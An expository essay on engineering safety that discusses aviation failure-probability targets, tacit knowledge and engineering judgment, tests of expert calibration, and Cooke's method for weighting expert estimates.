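Vrouwenvelder similarly treats a calculated probability as a degree of belief, because engineers usually lack the data for objective frequencies. They can revise this probability after an inspection or a test. He also divides hazards into those that designers foresee and deal with, those that are known in principle but that designers overlook or ignore, and those that nobody could have foreseen. A reliability calculation can include the first group. Most of the errors in the Zurich research probably belong to the second, since wrong sums and missing reinforcement are familiar hazards that someone failed to notice in a particular building.

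### One in a billion

Civil aviation has the best-known numerical target in engineering. Each type of catastrophic failure in an airliner's systems should have an average probability of no more than about one in a billion per flight hour. Unlike the structural targets, this figure started from actual accident records.

The usual account begins with the airliners of the mid-twentieth century, which had about one serious accident per million flight hours. Failures of aircraft systems, such as the controls or the electrical supply, caused roughly a tenth of these, or one accident per 10 million hours. The International Federation of Airworthiness describes the remaining steps. Less than one accident per 10 million hours became the objective for all systems together. A typical large aircraft was then assumed to have 100 failure conditions that could cause a fatal accident, and each received an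 equal share:

1/1,000,000 × 1/10 × 1/100 = 1/1,000,000,000

The accident rate in this derivation comes from observation, but the rest involves choices. Regulators had to decide that new aircraft should do at least as well as existing ones, another judgment based on past practice. The figure of 100 failure conditions is a round number. An aircraft with 300 of them, each exactly at the limit, would have a system-related accident about every 3 million hours.

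The size of the fleet also matters. Suppose an airliner type has 1,000 aircraft that each fly 3,000 hours a year for 30 years, or 90 million hours in total. One failure condition at the limit has about a 9% chance of occurring in that time, but a hundred such conditions would together cause about nine accidents. The target can therefore make any one failure very unlikely and still allow several crashes.

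No practical test programme could confirm a rate of one in a billion directly, so manufacturers calculate it from the failure rates of components. If two independent control channels each have a 1 in 100,000 chance of failing in a given hour, the chance that both fail in that hour is 1 in 10 billion, well inside the target. But if a fire or a shared design fault has a 1 in 10 million chance of disabling both in that hour, the true risk is about a thousand times higher. The calculation therefore depends on the engineers' judgment that the failures are independent.

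The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) recognises these limits. *System Design and Analysis* (2024), published by the FAA, describes its probability ranges as aids to engineering judgment, not goals for the accident rate. The FAA has kept the same values since the Concorde programme because it considers airliners' safety record in service acceptable. It also generally requires that no single failure can cause a catastrophe, however low the calculated probability of that failure. Where experience indicates that a failure can occur, a calculated probability below one in a billion is not enough to satisfy the rule.

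## What do experienced engineers know that is not written down?

When the FAA lets experience take precedence over a calculated probability, it assumes that engineers know things about failure that the calculation leaves out. Some of this knowledge is in accident reports and manuals, but some is tacit, meaning that engineers use it but have not put it, or cannot put it, fully into words.

Michael Polanyi, a Hungarian-born chemist who became a philosopher, introduced the idea. In *The Tacit Dimension* (1966) he wrote that "we can know more than we can tell", and gave the example of a familiar face, which people can pick out of a crowd without being able to say how. His earlier book *Personal Knowledge* (1958) used cycling. A cyclist who starts to tip over steers towards the side of the fall, and the resulting turn brings the bicycle upright again. For a bicycle leaning at an angle θ and moving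 at speed v, the turn that balances the lean has a radius of

r = v² / (g tan θ)

where g is the acceleration due to gravity. With a lean of 5 degrees, the radius is about 29 metres at 5 metres per second and about 7 metres at half that speed. Hardly any cyclists know this formula, and someone who memorised it would still fall off at the first attempt.

### Unwritten or unwritable

Practitioners leave things unwritten for several reasons, and the sociologist Harry Collins found most of them in one small study. *The TEA Set* (Collins, 1974) traced how British laboratories learned to build the TEA laser, a gas laser that works at atmospheric pressure. A Canadian defence laboratory had announced the laser in early 1970. In the summer of 1971 Collins interviewed members of seven British laboratories that had built one or were trying to, and he later interviewed at five North American laboratories.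 The equipment cost between £500 and £2,000, and anyone who had already built the simpler version of the laser could make another in a few days.

Nobody Harry Collins spoke to had built a working laser from written sources alone, although several had tried. The laboratories that succeeded had visited or telephoned people with a working laser, or had taken on someone who knew how to build one. In *Changing Order* (1985), Collins added that no one succeeded when the informant was a middleman who had never built one.

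Laboratories withheld some of the missing knowledge because they saw each other as competitors. One scientist told Collins that he always told the truth, "but not the whole truth." In other cases the informants did not know what mattered. A visitor from the Canadian laboratory saw that one laser worked because of the inductance of its transformer, which people at the time thought insignificant. Informants could also be wrong. One laboratory received equations for the shape of the electrodes, along with the impression that the machining had to be very precise, and found the job impossible. But lasers worked at another British laboratory, which filed the electrodes roughly to shape from templates, and at an American one, which used lengths of aluminium banister rail. Collins estimates that collaboration could have saved perhaps six months and £2,000.

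Someone who had noticed all of this and was willing to share it could write it on one page. Collins thinks that other knowledge may be impossible to write down even in principle. His example is the letter x in algebra. A student has to know that x means the same in chalk as in ballpoint, and on Tuesday as on Monday, but may stand for something different in the next equation. A full list of such rules would never end. Taber (2013), reviewing a later book by Collins, explains that Collins thinks society holds much of this knowledge, rather than individuals. Cycling in traffic, for example, takes balance but also depends on what drivers in that city expect of cyclists.

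The laser study is better evidence that some knowledge is unwritten than that it cannot be written. It covers a dozen laboratories and one device, and secrecy explains some of the failures. What can be written down also changes over time. A later article on the laser included scale drawings and manufacturers' part numbers, although one American laboratory began by phoning the authors to check the tolerances. Collins's *Tacit Knowledge, Trust and the Q of Sapphire* (2001) discusses a Russian measurement that took Western physicists about 20 years to repeat, and suggests that a small addition to experimental reports would help others reproduce results. For safety, this means that some of what experienced engineers know could go into a code or a checklist if someone collected it, and the rest has to pass from person to person.

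### What a designer knows

Walter Vincenti (1990), an aeronautical engineer who became a historian, worked out what kinds of knowledge designers use. His book *What Engineers Know and How They Know It* lists six:

- Fundamental design concepts: how a device works and what its normal arrangement is, such as an aeroplane with its wings in front and its tail behind.
- Criteria and specifications, which turn a vague aim such as "strong enough" into numbers.
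- Theoretical tools, such as the formula wL²/8 for the floor beam.
- Quantitative data, such as the measured strength of a grade of steel.
- Practical considerations that people pick up at work, for instance how much room a mechanic needs to get a tool behind a panel.
- Design instrumentalities, Vincenti's name for the procedures, ways of thinking and skills of judgment with which designers go about a task.

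Schmidt (2008), a structural engineer, introduced Vincenti's categories of engineering knowledge to his own field. Most of the theory and data is in books, but practical considerations and skills of judgment are much harder to find in print. However, *Methods as a form of engineering knowledge* argues that explicit know-how about procedures is a separate kind of knowledge that fits Vincenti's categories badly.

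His chapter on the handling of aircraft, which covers 1918 to 1943, describes how engineers put tacit knowledge on paper. Pilots could soon tell whether an aeroplane handled well, but described it in terms too vague for a designer to use. In 1919 Edward Warner and F. H. Norton, at the US government's aeronautical laboratory at Langley, Virginia, began to measure how far and how hard a pilot had to move the stick at different speeds. They still did not know which values made an aeroplane handle well. In the mid-1930s Warner, by then a consultant, wrote a list of handling requirements for a planned Douglas airliner, including one on a slow oscillation in which an aircraft gently climbs and dives. Engineers at Langley then put instruments into aircraft and compared the readings with the pilots' opinions. They found that pilots cared very little about the slow oscillation but a good deal about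 how hard they had to pull on the stick in a tight turn.

Robert Gilruth, who led the later tests, expressed this as pounds of pull on the controls for each additional g, where 1 g is the ordinary force of gravity. His requirements, which became public in 1943, set a maximum of 6 pounds per g for fighters and 50 for transports and heavy bombers. They also required a pull of at least 30 pounds to reach the greatest load any aircraft was designed for, so that a careless tug would not overload the wings. A fighter built for 8 g starts from 1 g in level flight, so the pull at its limit could be at most 6 × 7 = 42 pounds, which left the designer a range of 30 to 42 pounds.

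The work took about 25 years. By the end, pilots could probably explain their feel for an aircraft no better than before, but engineers had found a measurement that agreed with it. Such efforts have limits, as another of Vincenti's cases, the flush riveting of aircraft skins, shows. Mechanics developed a feel for how much pressure to apply, and that knowledge remained largely tacit.

Eugene Ferguson, an engineer and historian, argued in *Engineering and the Mind's Eye* (1992) that designers think largely in pictures, imagining a device and sketching it before they calculate anything. Engineering schools had cut drawing and workshop time in favour of mathematics, and he feared they were producing graduates who could analyse a design without seeing what was wrong with it. His evidence, mostly old drawings and notebooks, supports the claim that engineers thought visually more strongly than the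 claim that those who don't are more dangerous.

Donald Schön, in *The Reflective Practitioner* (1983), watched professionals at work. In his best-known case, an architecture student cannot make her school building fit a sloping site. Her teacher imposes a layout of L-shaped classrooms stepping down the hill, checks how this affects the levels, finds that the steps could make good nooks for small children, and changes the plan to use them. Schön calls this way of revising a problem while solving it reflection-in-action. An engineer who consults a design code, by contrast, has already decided what the problem is.

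### Engineering judgment

Ralph Peck, an American foundation engineer, thought that a "sense of proportion" was central to engineering judgment. In a 1991 interview summarised in *Ralph Peck on Engineering Judgement (Video)*, he said this included being able to tell whether a result has the right order of magnitude. Suppose a misplaced decimal point gives the floor beam a required section modulus of 2.4 cubic inches instead of 24. The catalogue lists a beam 3 or 4 inches deep for that value. An engineer who has seen many 20-foot floors knows that the beam should be about a foot deep and looks for the mistake.

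Peck also described engineers who solved the wrong problem because they accepted an unrealistic limit on movement without asking where it came from. For example, a client might insist that no column of a building settle more than 6 mm. Damage mostly occurs when one column settles more than its neighbour, and a common rule of thumb is that walls start to crack when the difference reaches about 1/300 of the distance between the columns, or 20 mm for columns 6 metres apart. An engineer who accepts the 6 mm limit without question may design very expensive foundations to prevent harmless movement. Peck complained in a 1980 lecture of the myth that "only what can be calculated constitutes engineering" (quoted in Canadian Geotechnical Society, 2012).

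In *A Plea for Judgment*, the philosopher Michael Davis (2011) defines judgment as a disposition, including the ability, to act as competent members of a discipline act. Someone who has all of an engineer's knowledge without this disposition is useful in the way that a reference book is. People can exercise judgment only where reasons conflict and no fixed procedure settles the matter. Betting on heads in a fair coin toss, for example, is a decision but involves no judgment.

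Davis distinguishes judgment from habit, which people follow whether or not it suits the case, and from any intuition regarded as certain. Judgment can be very fast, as when an engineer has a gut feeling that a seal won't hold. It is also personal. People have more reason to trust an engineer's opinion of a bridge if she has walked it and crawled among its girders, and two competent engineers may recommend different designs without either making a mistake. Davis still thinks others can evaluate a person's judgment by its results when these are clear, and otherwise by the reasons the person gives.

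The body that accredits American engineering degrees now expects graduates to be able to use engineering judgment to draw conclusions. Francis and colleagues point out that teachers have few practical frameworks for developing or assessing this ability.

### What this knowledge does for safety

Experienced engineers can notice when a site does not fit the model. Suppose a builder drills 25 boreholes, each 10 cm wide, on a one-hectare site. Together they sample about 0.2 square metres, or 1/50,000 of the area. The engineer draws straight lines to join the soil layers between the holes because there is no better information. Someone who has dug in the same valley before may see a patch of dark, wet clay in the excavation, suspect an old river channel, and stop the work to drill again.

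They also know when a clause in the code does not apply. A flat roof might have a required live load of 20 pounds per square foot. One inch of water weighs about 5.2 pounds per square foot, so 4 inches exceed that figure. The requirement is adequate if the roof drains, but far too low if the drains are blocked, because a parapet can then hold back a foot of water. Codes now include rules for trapped rainwater, so designers no longer need to know this from experience.

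Anticipating bad workmanship may be even more valuable, given how many failures come from human error. A concrete balcony that sticks out from a wall needs its steel bars near the top, where the concrete stretches. Workers walk on the bars while they pour the concrete. If the bars should lie 120 mm above the underside and boots push them down to 80 mm, the balcony loses about a third of its bending strength. The fault doesn't show in the finished surface, and the drawing and calculation are both correct. An engineer who has watched such a pour specifies stronger supports for the bars or goes to the site on the day to check.

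These benefits are plausible, but examples like these are easy to pick because engineers remember the clay they spotted and nobody counts the patches they missed. Tests of expert judgment give a better idea of how often it is right.

### What happens when practice stops

A profession can lose knowledge that exists only in people. In *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons*, MacKenzie and Spinardi (1995) argue that if nuclear weapons design stopped and no new generation learned the work, later designers would have to do something closer to reinventing the weapons than to copying them.

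Part of the evidence comes from interviews with nearly fifty current or retired members of American weapons laboratories, reported in MacKenzie's *Knowing Machines* (1996). The designers had computer programs of up to a million lines, but said they needed judgment to know which parts to trust. They considered a prediction pretty good if the measured yield came within 25% of it. Newcomers worked alongside senior designers for about five years before they became useful, and perhaps ten before they were fully trained. One designer tried to write everything down in a classified textbook but gave up because the subject was "too dynamic." One interviewee counted about fifty good designers in the country in the late 1980s.

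The other part comes from history. The first plan for the wartime laboratory at Los Alamos allowed for 43 people. Less than three years later its technical staff numbered about 3,000, largely because practical tasks that the physicists had thought simple turned out to be hard. In a 1995 newspaper article, *Isn't it time we forgot about the atomic bomb?*, the two sociologists add that the Soviet Union took four years to copy the American design, slightly longer than the Americans had taken to develop it, even though a spy had supplied a detailed description.

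Lack of skill may explain only a small part of the Soviet delay because, as the article acknowledges, the country was in ruins and had to build a plutonium industry. The interviews may be biased, because some of the designers' testimony formed part of a campaign against a ban on nuclear testing, and MacKenzie and Spinardi warn that some of it may be an elite group defending its own occupation. They also accept that people willing to take short cuts might build a crude device fairly quickly.

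The United States stopped testing nuclear weapons in 1992. Gusterson (2005), an anthropologist who studied the laboratories, describes how the remaining scientists turned to simulated tests and tried to train a new generation to maintain weapons they could not test. Even a new glue could make design teams fear that an ageing weapon would no longer work. More recently, Ritchie (2023), in *Irreversibility and Nuclear Disarmament*, counts the erosion of tacit knowledge among the things that would make disarmament hard to reverse.

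Loss of skill would matter for ordinary safety standards too. When ASME lowered its safety factor for boilers to 3.5, it relied on the quality of welding and inspection at the time. If experienced welders retire and their replacements are less skilled, a boiler built from the same drawing with the same safety factor will be more dangerous, and the code will not reflect the added risk.

### Can anyone check it?

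Critics object that tacit knowledge is convenient to appeal to. An engineer who says "in my judgment it is safe" and cannot explain why gives an outsider nothing to examine. The laser laboratories illustrate the problem, because a scientist who could not explain something looked to outsiders much like one who would not explain it.

During construction of the Hartford Civic Center in Connecticut in the early 1970s, the roof sagged about twice as much as its designers had calculated. They said that differences between theory and practice were to be expected. That answer sounds like experience, and on most projects it might have been right, but here it let them dismiss a measurement that showed their model was wrong. The roof fell under snow in January 1978, a few hours after thousands of basketball spectators had gone home.

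Defenders answer that colleagues can examine a judgment even if outsiders can't. At the weapons laboratories, other designers intensively reviewed every design before it went into production. MacKenzie reports that one designer told Gusterson he had seen men in tears over how colleagues received their proposals. This is real scrutiny, but the reviewers have learned from the same people as the designer and may share the same mistakes.

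The other defence is that results test judgment. They do for a weather forecaster, who finds out the next day whether she was right, but they are a poor test when the disasters are rare. Suppose one engineer's buildings each have a 1 in 10,000 chance of collapsing during her career, and another's have a 1 in 1,000 chance. If each designs 100 buildings, the first has a 99% chance of never seeing a collapse and the second has a 90% chance. Both will probably retire with clean records and a reputation for sound judgment, even though the second engineer's buildings are ten times as dangerous.

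Demanding a full explanation every time would carry its own risk. In January 1986, engineers at the company that made the space shuttle's boosters argued against launching *Challenger* because they feared that cold would stiffen the rubber seals. They could not quantify the danger well enough to convince their managers and NASA, and the launch went ahead. The shuttle broke apart and all seven people aboard died. The engineers had been able to say which part might fail and under what conditions, which seems a fair thing to ask of any expert. People often cannot say how they recognise a danger, but they can usually say what they expect to happen, and others can then look for evidence or run a test.

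### Knowing the danger and deciding who bears it

Even if an expert is right about what will fail, that doesn't show how much risk other people should bear. The two claims are easy to confuse because experts often make both in one sentence, such as "this bridge isn't safe enough."

Suppose an engineer inspects a cracked bridge and puts the chance of collapse in the coming year at 1 in 100. A collapse would kill about 20 people, and closing the bridge for repairs would cost the town $3 million. Closing it would prevent an expected 0.2 deaths, at a cost of $15 million per death prevented. If the chance of collapse is only 1 in 1,000, that cost rises to $150 million. The engineer's knowledge is valuable because few people without her experience could tell which estimate of the chance is closer to the truth. But her knowledge of cracks doesn't determine whether $15 million is too much to pay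 to prevent a death, or whether the town should spend the money on its hospital instead.

Davis might object that this separates facts and values too neatly. He argues that good engineering judgment is impossible without ethics, and that technical standards are mostly ethical standards. But he defines ethics as the morally permissible standards that everyone in a discipline wants everyone else in it to follow. This definition explains why an engineer should not skip a check that her colleagues rely on, but it does not give the people under the bridge any say, because they are not members of the discipline.

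The separation is still hard to make in practice. An apprentice who hears "that looks too thin" a hundred times learns both how steel behaves and how much risk the office usually accepts. Neither the apprentice nor the master may be able to tell the two apart. The aircraft engineers at Langley largely avoided this problem because they turned pilots' feel for a good aeroplane into numbers, and the pilots were also the people most at risk if those numbers were wrong.

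The weapons designers were in a different position when they argued against a test ban. Their experience was good evidence of how uncertain they would be about an untested weapon. But whether the country should accept that uncertainty in exchange for a ban was a political question, and designing warheads gave them no special authority to answer it.

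## How accurate is engineering judgment when it is tested?

An unusually direct test of engineering judgment is to have engineers predict how high an embankment on soft clay will stand, then add earth until the ground gives way. In the 1970s Mary Ellen Hynes and Erik Vanmarcke compared experts' predictions with the result of such a test. Fischhoff describes the comparison in *Risk*, a guide he wrote for a committee of the US National Research Council. Several internationally known geotechnical engineers, who specialise in soil and rock, estimated the height at which the embankment would fail and gave a range around each estimate, but the true height lay outside every range.

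In the usual account, seven engineers gave 50% intervals, ranges with an even chance of containing the true value. The site was probably a 40-foot embankment in Massachusetts that had stood on 120 feet of clay since 1968. According to *Undrained Deformation Behavior of Partially Consolidated Boston Blue Clay*, the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and the state's public works department planned to load one section of the embankment to complete failure in the summer of 1974.

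Experts are well calibrated if they are right as often as they expect to be. A well-calibrated engineer's 50% interval misses half the time, so the chance that seven such engineers, judging independently, would all miss is (1/2)⁷, or 1 in 128. The seven misses therefore look like strong evidence that the ranges were too narrow. The width of the intervals is a little uncertain, because a slide in Baecher and Bonaparte's *27th Spencer J. Buchanan Lecture* (2019) labels a figure credited to Hynes and Vanmarcke "95% bounds". With 95% intervals, the chance of seven misses would be (1/20)⁷, or about 1 in 1.3 billion.

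But the engineers' errors were probably not independent, because they would have relied on similar soil tests and learned much the same theory. Suppose that the shared data are misleading on one site in five, and that each engineer misses 90% of the time on those sites and 40% of the time on the others. Each engineer is still perfectly calibrated, since 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.4 = 0.5. The chance that all seven miss on a given site is 0.2 × 0.9⁷ + 0.8 × 0.4⁷, or about 1 in 10.

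A single embankment is therefore weaker evidence of individual overconfidence than the figure of 1 in 128 suggests. But an owner who pays for six more opinions is still not protected against a mistake that all seven engineers share. Gregory Baecher, the geotechnical engineer who showed the slide, concludes that a group often forecasts better than any of its members. This happens when the members' errors differ enough to cancel out.

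The same overconfidence appears in physics, where the experts know far more about their subject. Fischhoff and Max Henrion studied published estimates of physical constants such as the speed of light. The physicists' uncertainty ranges shrank over the decades as measurements improved, but at most points they were too narrow, and new best estimates often fell outside the old ranges.

### Predictions at Ballina and elsewhere

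Early predictions for the Ballina bypass, a road in New South Wales, proved inaccurate, and engineers had to make costly adjustments during construction. The Australian Geomechanics Society's *Insights from the Ballina bypass prediction exercise* describes how researchers at the University of Newcastle investigated why. They built a 3-metre-high embankment on soft clay, published detailed soil tests, and invited engineers and academics to predict how far the embankment would settle, how far the ground would move sideways, and how much pressure would build up in the water between the soil particles. Entrants also had to comment on their own uncertainty. The organisers held a symposium on the results in September 2016.

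*Predicted and measured behaviour of a test embankment on Ballina clay* (2018) reports that predictions treating the clay as a single uniform layer matched the settlement well, but not the water pressure or the sideways movement. In *Predicted and measured behaviour of an embankment on PVD-improved Ballina clay*, Lim, Pineda and colleagues allowed the soil's properties to vary with depth, but their advance predictions still disagreed somewhat with the total settlement and with the rate at which the water pressure fell. The first paper's settlement prediction may have been accurate partly by luck, with two errors cancelling out. Its error on water pressure could matter more for safety, since high pressure weakens clay and brings an embankment closer to sliding.

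Both teams also published "Class C" predictions, which engineers make after the event, unlike "Class A" predictions, which they make beforehand. Class C predictions can help improve a model, but they are a poor test of judgment because the modeller already knows the answer. Memory is also a poor substitute for a written prediction. Fischhoff notes that people misremember their forecasts and exaggerate how much they knew in advance.

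Predictions for an ordinary highway embankment can be much less accurate. *Resolving major discrepancies between predicted and monitored settlements of a highway embankment* describes one whose designers expected the ground to settle by 125 to 300 mm over a year and a half. It had almost finished settling within a year. In some places it sank nearly four times as much as predicted and in others less than a fifth as much, so multiplying every prediction by the same factor could not have corrected both errors.

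Poor predictions like those in these exercises do not necessarily make a structure dangerous. A designer who overestimates the strength of clay by 20% can still build a stable embankment if the safety factor is 1.5. Engineers can also watch their instruments and stop adding earth when the ground moves too fast. But the results suggest that an engineer's confidence is not enough to justify a small safety margin.

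### When can people trust an expert's intuition?

Daniel Kahneman had studied errors of intuition, while Gary Klein had studied experts such as fire commanders, whose fast decisions often worked. In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), the two psychologists agreed on two conditions for trusting an expert's intuition. The environment must have stable regularities, so that the signs an expert notices help predict what will happen. The expert must also have had enough practice, with feedback, to learn those regularities. An expert's confidence is a poor guide to whether these conditions hold.

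Weather forecasters meet both conditions, since the atmosphere follows physical laws and they learn the outcome within a day. They also have historical records and computer predictions to work from. Fischhoff reports that when American forecasters give a 70% chance of measurable rain or snow, it falls about 70% of the time. But a forecaster in a town where it rains on 30% of days could be perfectly calibrated by announcing a 30% chance every morning. That forecast wouldn't help anyone decide whether to carry an umbrella, so a good test of experts also has to reward them for being informative.

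*Expert Judgement of Probability and Risk* (Wright, Bolger and Rowe, 2009) reviews research on other occupations. Studies found good calibration among bridge players and in forecasts of horse races and interest rates, and poor calibration among clinical psychologists and people who judge maize. Blackjack dealers see thousands of hands a week in a game with fixed odds, but they estimated the frequency of particular hands no better than lay people did, possibly because they had no reason to pay attention to the outcomes.

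Acting on a judgment can also spoil the feedback on it. Wright and colleagues repeat an example from the psychologist Hillel Einhorn, in which a busy waiter gives worse service to customers who look likely to tip badly. They then leave small tips, which seems to prove him right. Engineers face a similar problem. If an engineer thinks a slope will slide and has it drained, and the slope then stands, nobody can tell whether the drains saved it or it would have stood anyway. Draining it was probably still the right choice, but the engineer has learned very little about her judgment.

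The conditions can therefore hold for one part of an engineer's work and fail for another. An engineer who predicts the settlement of 50 road embankments can check every prediction within a few years, but one who judges the safety of dams gets almost no such feedback. Fischhoff, writing in the 1980s, noted that about one dam in 300 collapsed when first filled, but that civil engineers did not routinely estimate the chance of failure for completed dams. Without such estimates, they could not learn even from the failures that did happen.

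Wright and colleagues also looked for evidence for the widely held belief that experts judge the size of risks more accurately than the public. The nine studies they found gave it little support. Nine studies are too few to show that experts have no advantage, and ranking hazards in general is quite different from judging one particular dam. Still, the studies give no reason to assume that people who know a technology automatically judge its risks well.

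### Cooke's method

When experts vary this much, people who need their advice must decide which of them to believe. Roger Cooke, a mathematician at Delft University of Technology, developed a way to test the experts first. His method, which he calls the classical model, is the best-known form of structured expert elicitation, in which an analyst collects and combines experts' estimates by fixed rules. Cooke's *Supplementary Information for Structured Expert Judgment* (2022) lists publications on subjects from ice sheets to diseases that spread through food and water.

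The analyst first writes the questions the study needs to answer, such as how fast water will seep through a dam. The analyst then adds seed questions from the same field, such as the measured strength of a clay sample from another site. The experts do not know the answers to the seed questions, but the analyst knows them or will soon learn them. For each question, experts commonly give three figures: a low one that the true value has a 5% chance of falling below, a middle one with a 50% chance, and a high one with a 95% chance.

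The next step is to score each expert's calibration. Over ten seed questions, a perfectly calibrated expert should on average have 0.5 true values below the low figure, 4.5 between the low and middle figures, 4.5 between the middle and high figures, and 0.5 above the high figure. The analyst measures how far the expert departs from this pattern as

2N Σ s ln(s/p)

where N is the number of questions, s is the share of true values that fell into each band and p is the share that should have done so. The score is the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would do at least this badly by chance. Colson and Cooke (2017), in *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment*, prefer to call it "statistical accuracy", because engineers tend to think that calibrating experts means adjusting their answers like the scale of an instrument.

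Experts also receive a score for informativeness, which is higher when they concentrate their probability on a small part of the plausible scale. The formula is Σ p ln(p/r), where p is the probability assigned to each band and r is the share of the scale that the band covers. The analyst multiplies the two scores to get the expert's weight.

Suppose two engineers answer ten questions on a scale from 0 to 100. For every question, Anna gives 30, 50 and 70, and Ben gives 40, 50 and 60.

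| | Ideal | Anna | Ben |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| True values below the low figure | 0.5 | 1 | 3 |
| Between low and middle | 4.5 | 4 | 2 |
| Between middle and high | 4.5 | 4 | 2 |
| Above the high figure | 0.5 | 1 | 3 |
| Statistical accuracy | | 0.83 | 0.0018 |
| Informativeness | | 0.55 | 1.15 |
| Product | | 0.46 | 0.0021 |
| Share of the weight | | 99.5% | 0.5% |

Ben's answers are about twice as informative as Anna's, but he gets almost no weight because six of the ten true values fell outside his ranges. In the full method, the analyst also sets a minimum accuracy, chosen to give the best combined score, and ignores experts who fall below it, so Ben might get no weight at all.

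Finally, the analyst takes the weighted average of the experts' probability distributions for each question that the study needs to answer. Averaging their low and high figures instead can produce a range that every expert considers impossible. For example, if one expert is sure that a value lies between 0 and 10 and another is sure that it lies between 90 and 100, the averaged range is 45 to 55. Averaging the distributions keeps both of the original ranges as possibilities. Colson and Cooke report that in 18 of 33 studies, averaging the experts' figures gave results so overconfident that they failed a standard statistical test.

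### Does the weighting help?

Those 33 studies, from 2006 to March 2015, had panels of 4 to 21 experts who each answered 7 to 17 seed questions. In a later article, *Expert elicitation using the classical model to validate experts*, Colson and Cooke report that fewer than a third of the experts were statistically accurate. Organisations had chosen these people for their knowledge, so a strong reputation evidently does not guarantee good calibration.

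Cooke's method, which weights experts by performance, had a better combined score than the simplest alternative, giving every expert the same weight, in 32 of the 33 studies. But this comparison used the same seed questions to set the weights and to judge the result, which favors Cooke's method. An ideal test would use the questions that the study was meant to answer, though the true answers to those rarely become available.

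Researchers therefore hold back some seed questions, set the weights with the rest, and test the weighted panel on the ones they held back. Robert Clemen first tried this with 14 earlier studies, leaving out one question at a time. Performance weighting won in nine of them. If each study were a coin flip, nine or more wins would occur about 21% of the time, so his result was inconclusive. Lin and Cheng later extended the test to 40 studies and found that the weighted panels did worse on questions that had not been used to set the weights.

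Colson and Cooke used 80% of the seed questions to set the weights and the rest to test them. Performance weighting had the better combined score in 26 of the 33 studies, a result that would occur by chance about once in 1,000 times if the two methods were equally good. Its statistical accuracy on the held-out questions was only about 75% of that of equal weighting, but it scored better overall because its answers were about twice as informative. *Out-of-Sample Validation for Structured Expert Judgment of Asian Carp Establishment*, a study of invasive fish, also found that performance weighting lost some of its advantage on held-out questions but still beat equal weighting.

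The dispute is partly about what counts as better. The combined score multiplies accuracy by informativeness, so it rises by 50% when accuracy falls by a quarter and informativeness doubles. But for someone choosing the height of a flood wall, a narrow range that misses the truth could be much worse than a wide one that contains it, and equal weights might be safer. Cooke also has an obvious interest in his own method succeeding, although he and Colson openly report the loss of accuracy. The evidence for testing experts seems stronger than the evidence for weighting them this way.

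### Very small probabilities

Seed questions usually have measurable answers, such as the strength of a soil sample. Safety decisions often depend on very small probabilities, and experts who answer seed questions well may not be as good at estimating those probabilities. Estimates of the space shuttle's chance of failure, for example, ranged from about 1 in 100 to 1 in 100,000.

The Brier score is a common way to score probabilities. It is the average of (p − o)², where p is the stated probability and o is 1 if the event happens and 0 if not. Lower scores are better. A forecaster who gives a 70% chance of rain scores 0.09 if it rains and 0.49 if it stays dry. If one engineer gives a dam a 1 in 1,000 chance of failing this year, another gives it 1 in 100,000, and the dam stands, they score 0.000001 and 0.0000000001. The difference is negligible, even though the first engineer thinks the dam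 is a hundred times as likely to fail.

A profession can test its estimates better by pooling them. If engineers gave each of 300 new dams a 1 in 10,000 chance of collapsing when first filled, their estimates would imply only about a 3% chance that any of them would collapse. A single collapse would be a good reason to doubt the estimates.

Baecher goes further and says analysts should never ask experts for the probabilities of rare events. He thinks it is usually better to ask for the inputs to a model, such as the strength of the clay, and calculate the chance of failure from those. In an earlier study, however, Wright and colleagues asked people for the probabilities of simple events and combined them by the laws of probability. The results were more consistent than people's direct guesses about the combined events, but no better calibrated. Baecher may still be right about dams, because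 an engineering model adds knowledge of physics as well as arithmetic, but biased inputs will still produce a biased probability.

The accuracy of even a careful panel's estimates can remain uncertain. In *Expert judgment-based reliability analysis of the Dutch flood defense system*, Rongen, Morales-Nápoles and Kok used Cooke's method to estimate failure probabilities for dikes along the Dutch Rhine from expert judgment. Engineers there often felt that the legally required models overestimated some of these probabilities. Comparing the experts' estimates with the models' can show where they disagree, but it would take a long record of floods to show which were more accurate.

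### Acceptability has no answer key

Events can support or undermine an estimate of a dam's chance of failing, but not the judgment that this chance is acceptable. Cooke's method needs seed questions with known answers, and nobody could supply one about what yearly chance of collapse the people below the dam should accept. If an analyst weighted ten engineers' opinions by their scores on soil mechanics, those who knew the most about soil would have the most influence over what risk is acceptable.

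Values also affect which facts experts estimate. Fischhoff cites Crouch and Wilson's comparison of American coal mines over 30 years. Accidental deaths per ton of coal fell sharply because each miner produced more, but deaths per employee rose slightly. Crouch and Wilson suggested that deaths per ton matter more to a country that needs a certain amount of coal, and deaths per employee to a union leader.

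## Why does judgment become too cautious or too confident?

Fischhoff and colleagues point out that engineers learn much more easily that a safety margin was too small than that it was too large. This favours caution, because a designer who puts 20% too much steel into a bridge will probably never find out.

Liability also makes engineers more cautious. An engineer whose floor collapses may face a lawsuit, an inquiry and the loss of her licence, while a client whose floor is stronger than necessary doesn't know there is anything to complain about. The client also pays for the extra steel, so when the engineer is unsure about a beam, the next size up is the safer choice for her, whether or not it is worth the money to the client.

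Caution also builds up when several specialists on a project each add their own safety margin. Suppose a hydrologist estimates the water pressure on a floodgate and adds 25%. A materials engineer asks for 30% more strength in case the steel is poor, and the structural designer adds 50% for errors in the theory. The gate ends up with 1.25 × 1.3 × 1.5, or about 2.4 times the strength the best estimates call for.

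Each allowance may be reasonable by itself. Suppose each specialist accepted a 1 in 20 chance that the allowance would prove too small, and that the three uncertainties are independent and follow lognormal curves. A single allowance that covers all three with the same 1 in 20 chance is

exp √((ln 1.25)² + (ln 1.3)² + (ln 1.5)²) ≈ 1.7

It is smaller because all three estimates are unlikely to be badly wrong at once. With a factor of 2.4, the chance falls to about 1 in 340. The people living behind the floodgate may deserve that much protection, but none of the three specialists decided on that level.

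### Extra strength, wasted and used

Excess strength usually stays hidden unless someone looks for it, as the American calibration team did when it found brick walls with five times their nominal strength. Much of the caution in the design of Scotland's Forth Bridge was deliberate. Henry Petroski, a civil engineer who studies failures, describes the bridge's origins in American Scientist (2004). Thomas Bouch was already building a light suspension bridge over the Forth when his Tay Bridge fell in 1879 with a train on it. The railway gave the job to John Fowler and Benjamin Baker, who designed a massive cantilever, a bridge whose arms reach out from its towers. They wanted it to restore public confidence by looking as if it could withstand anything.

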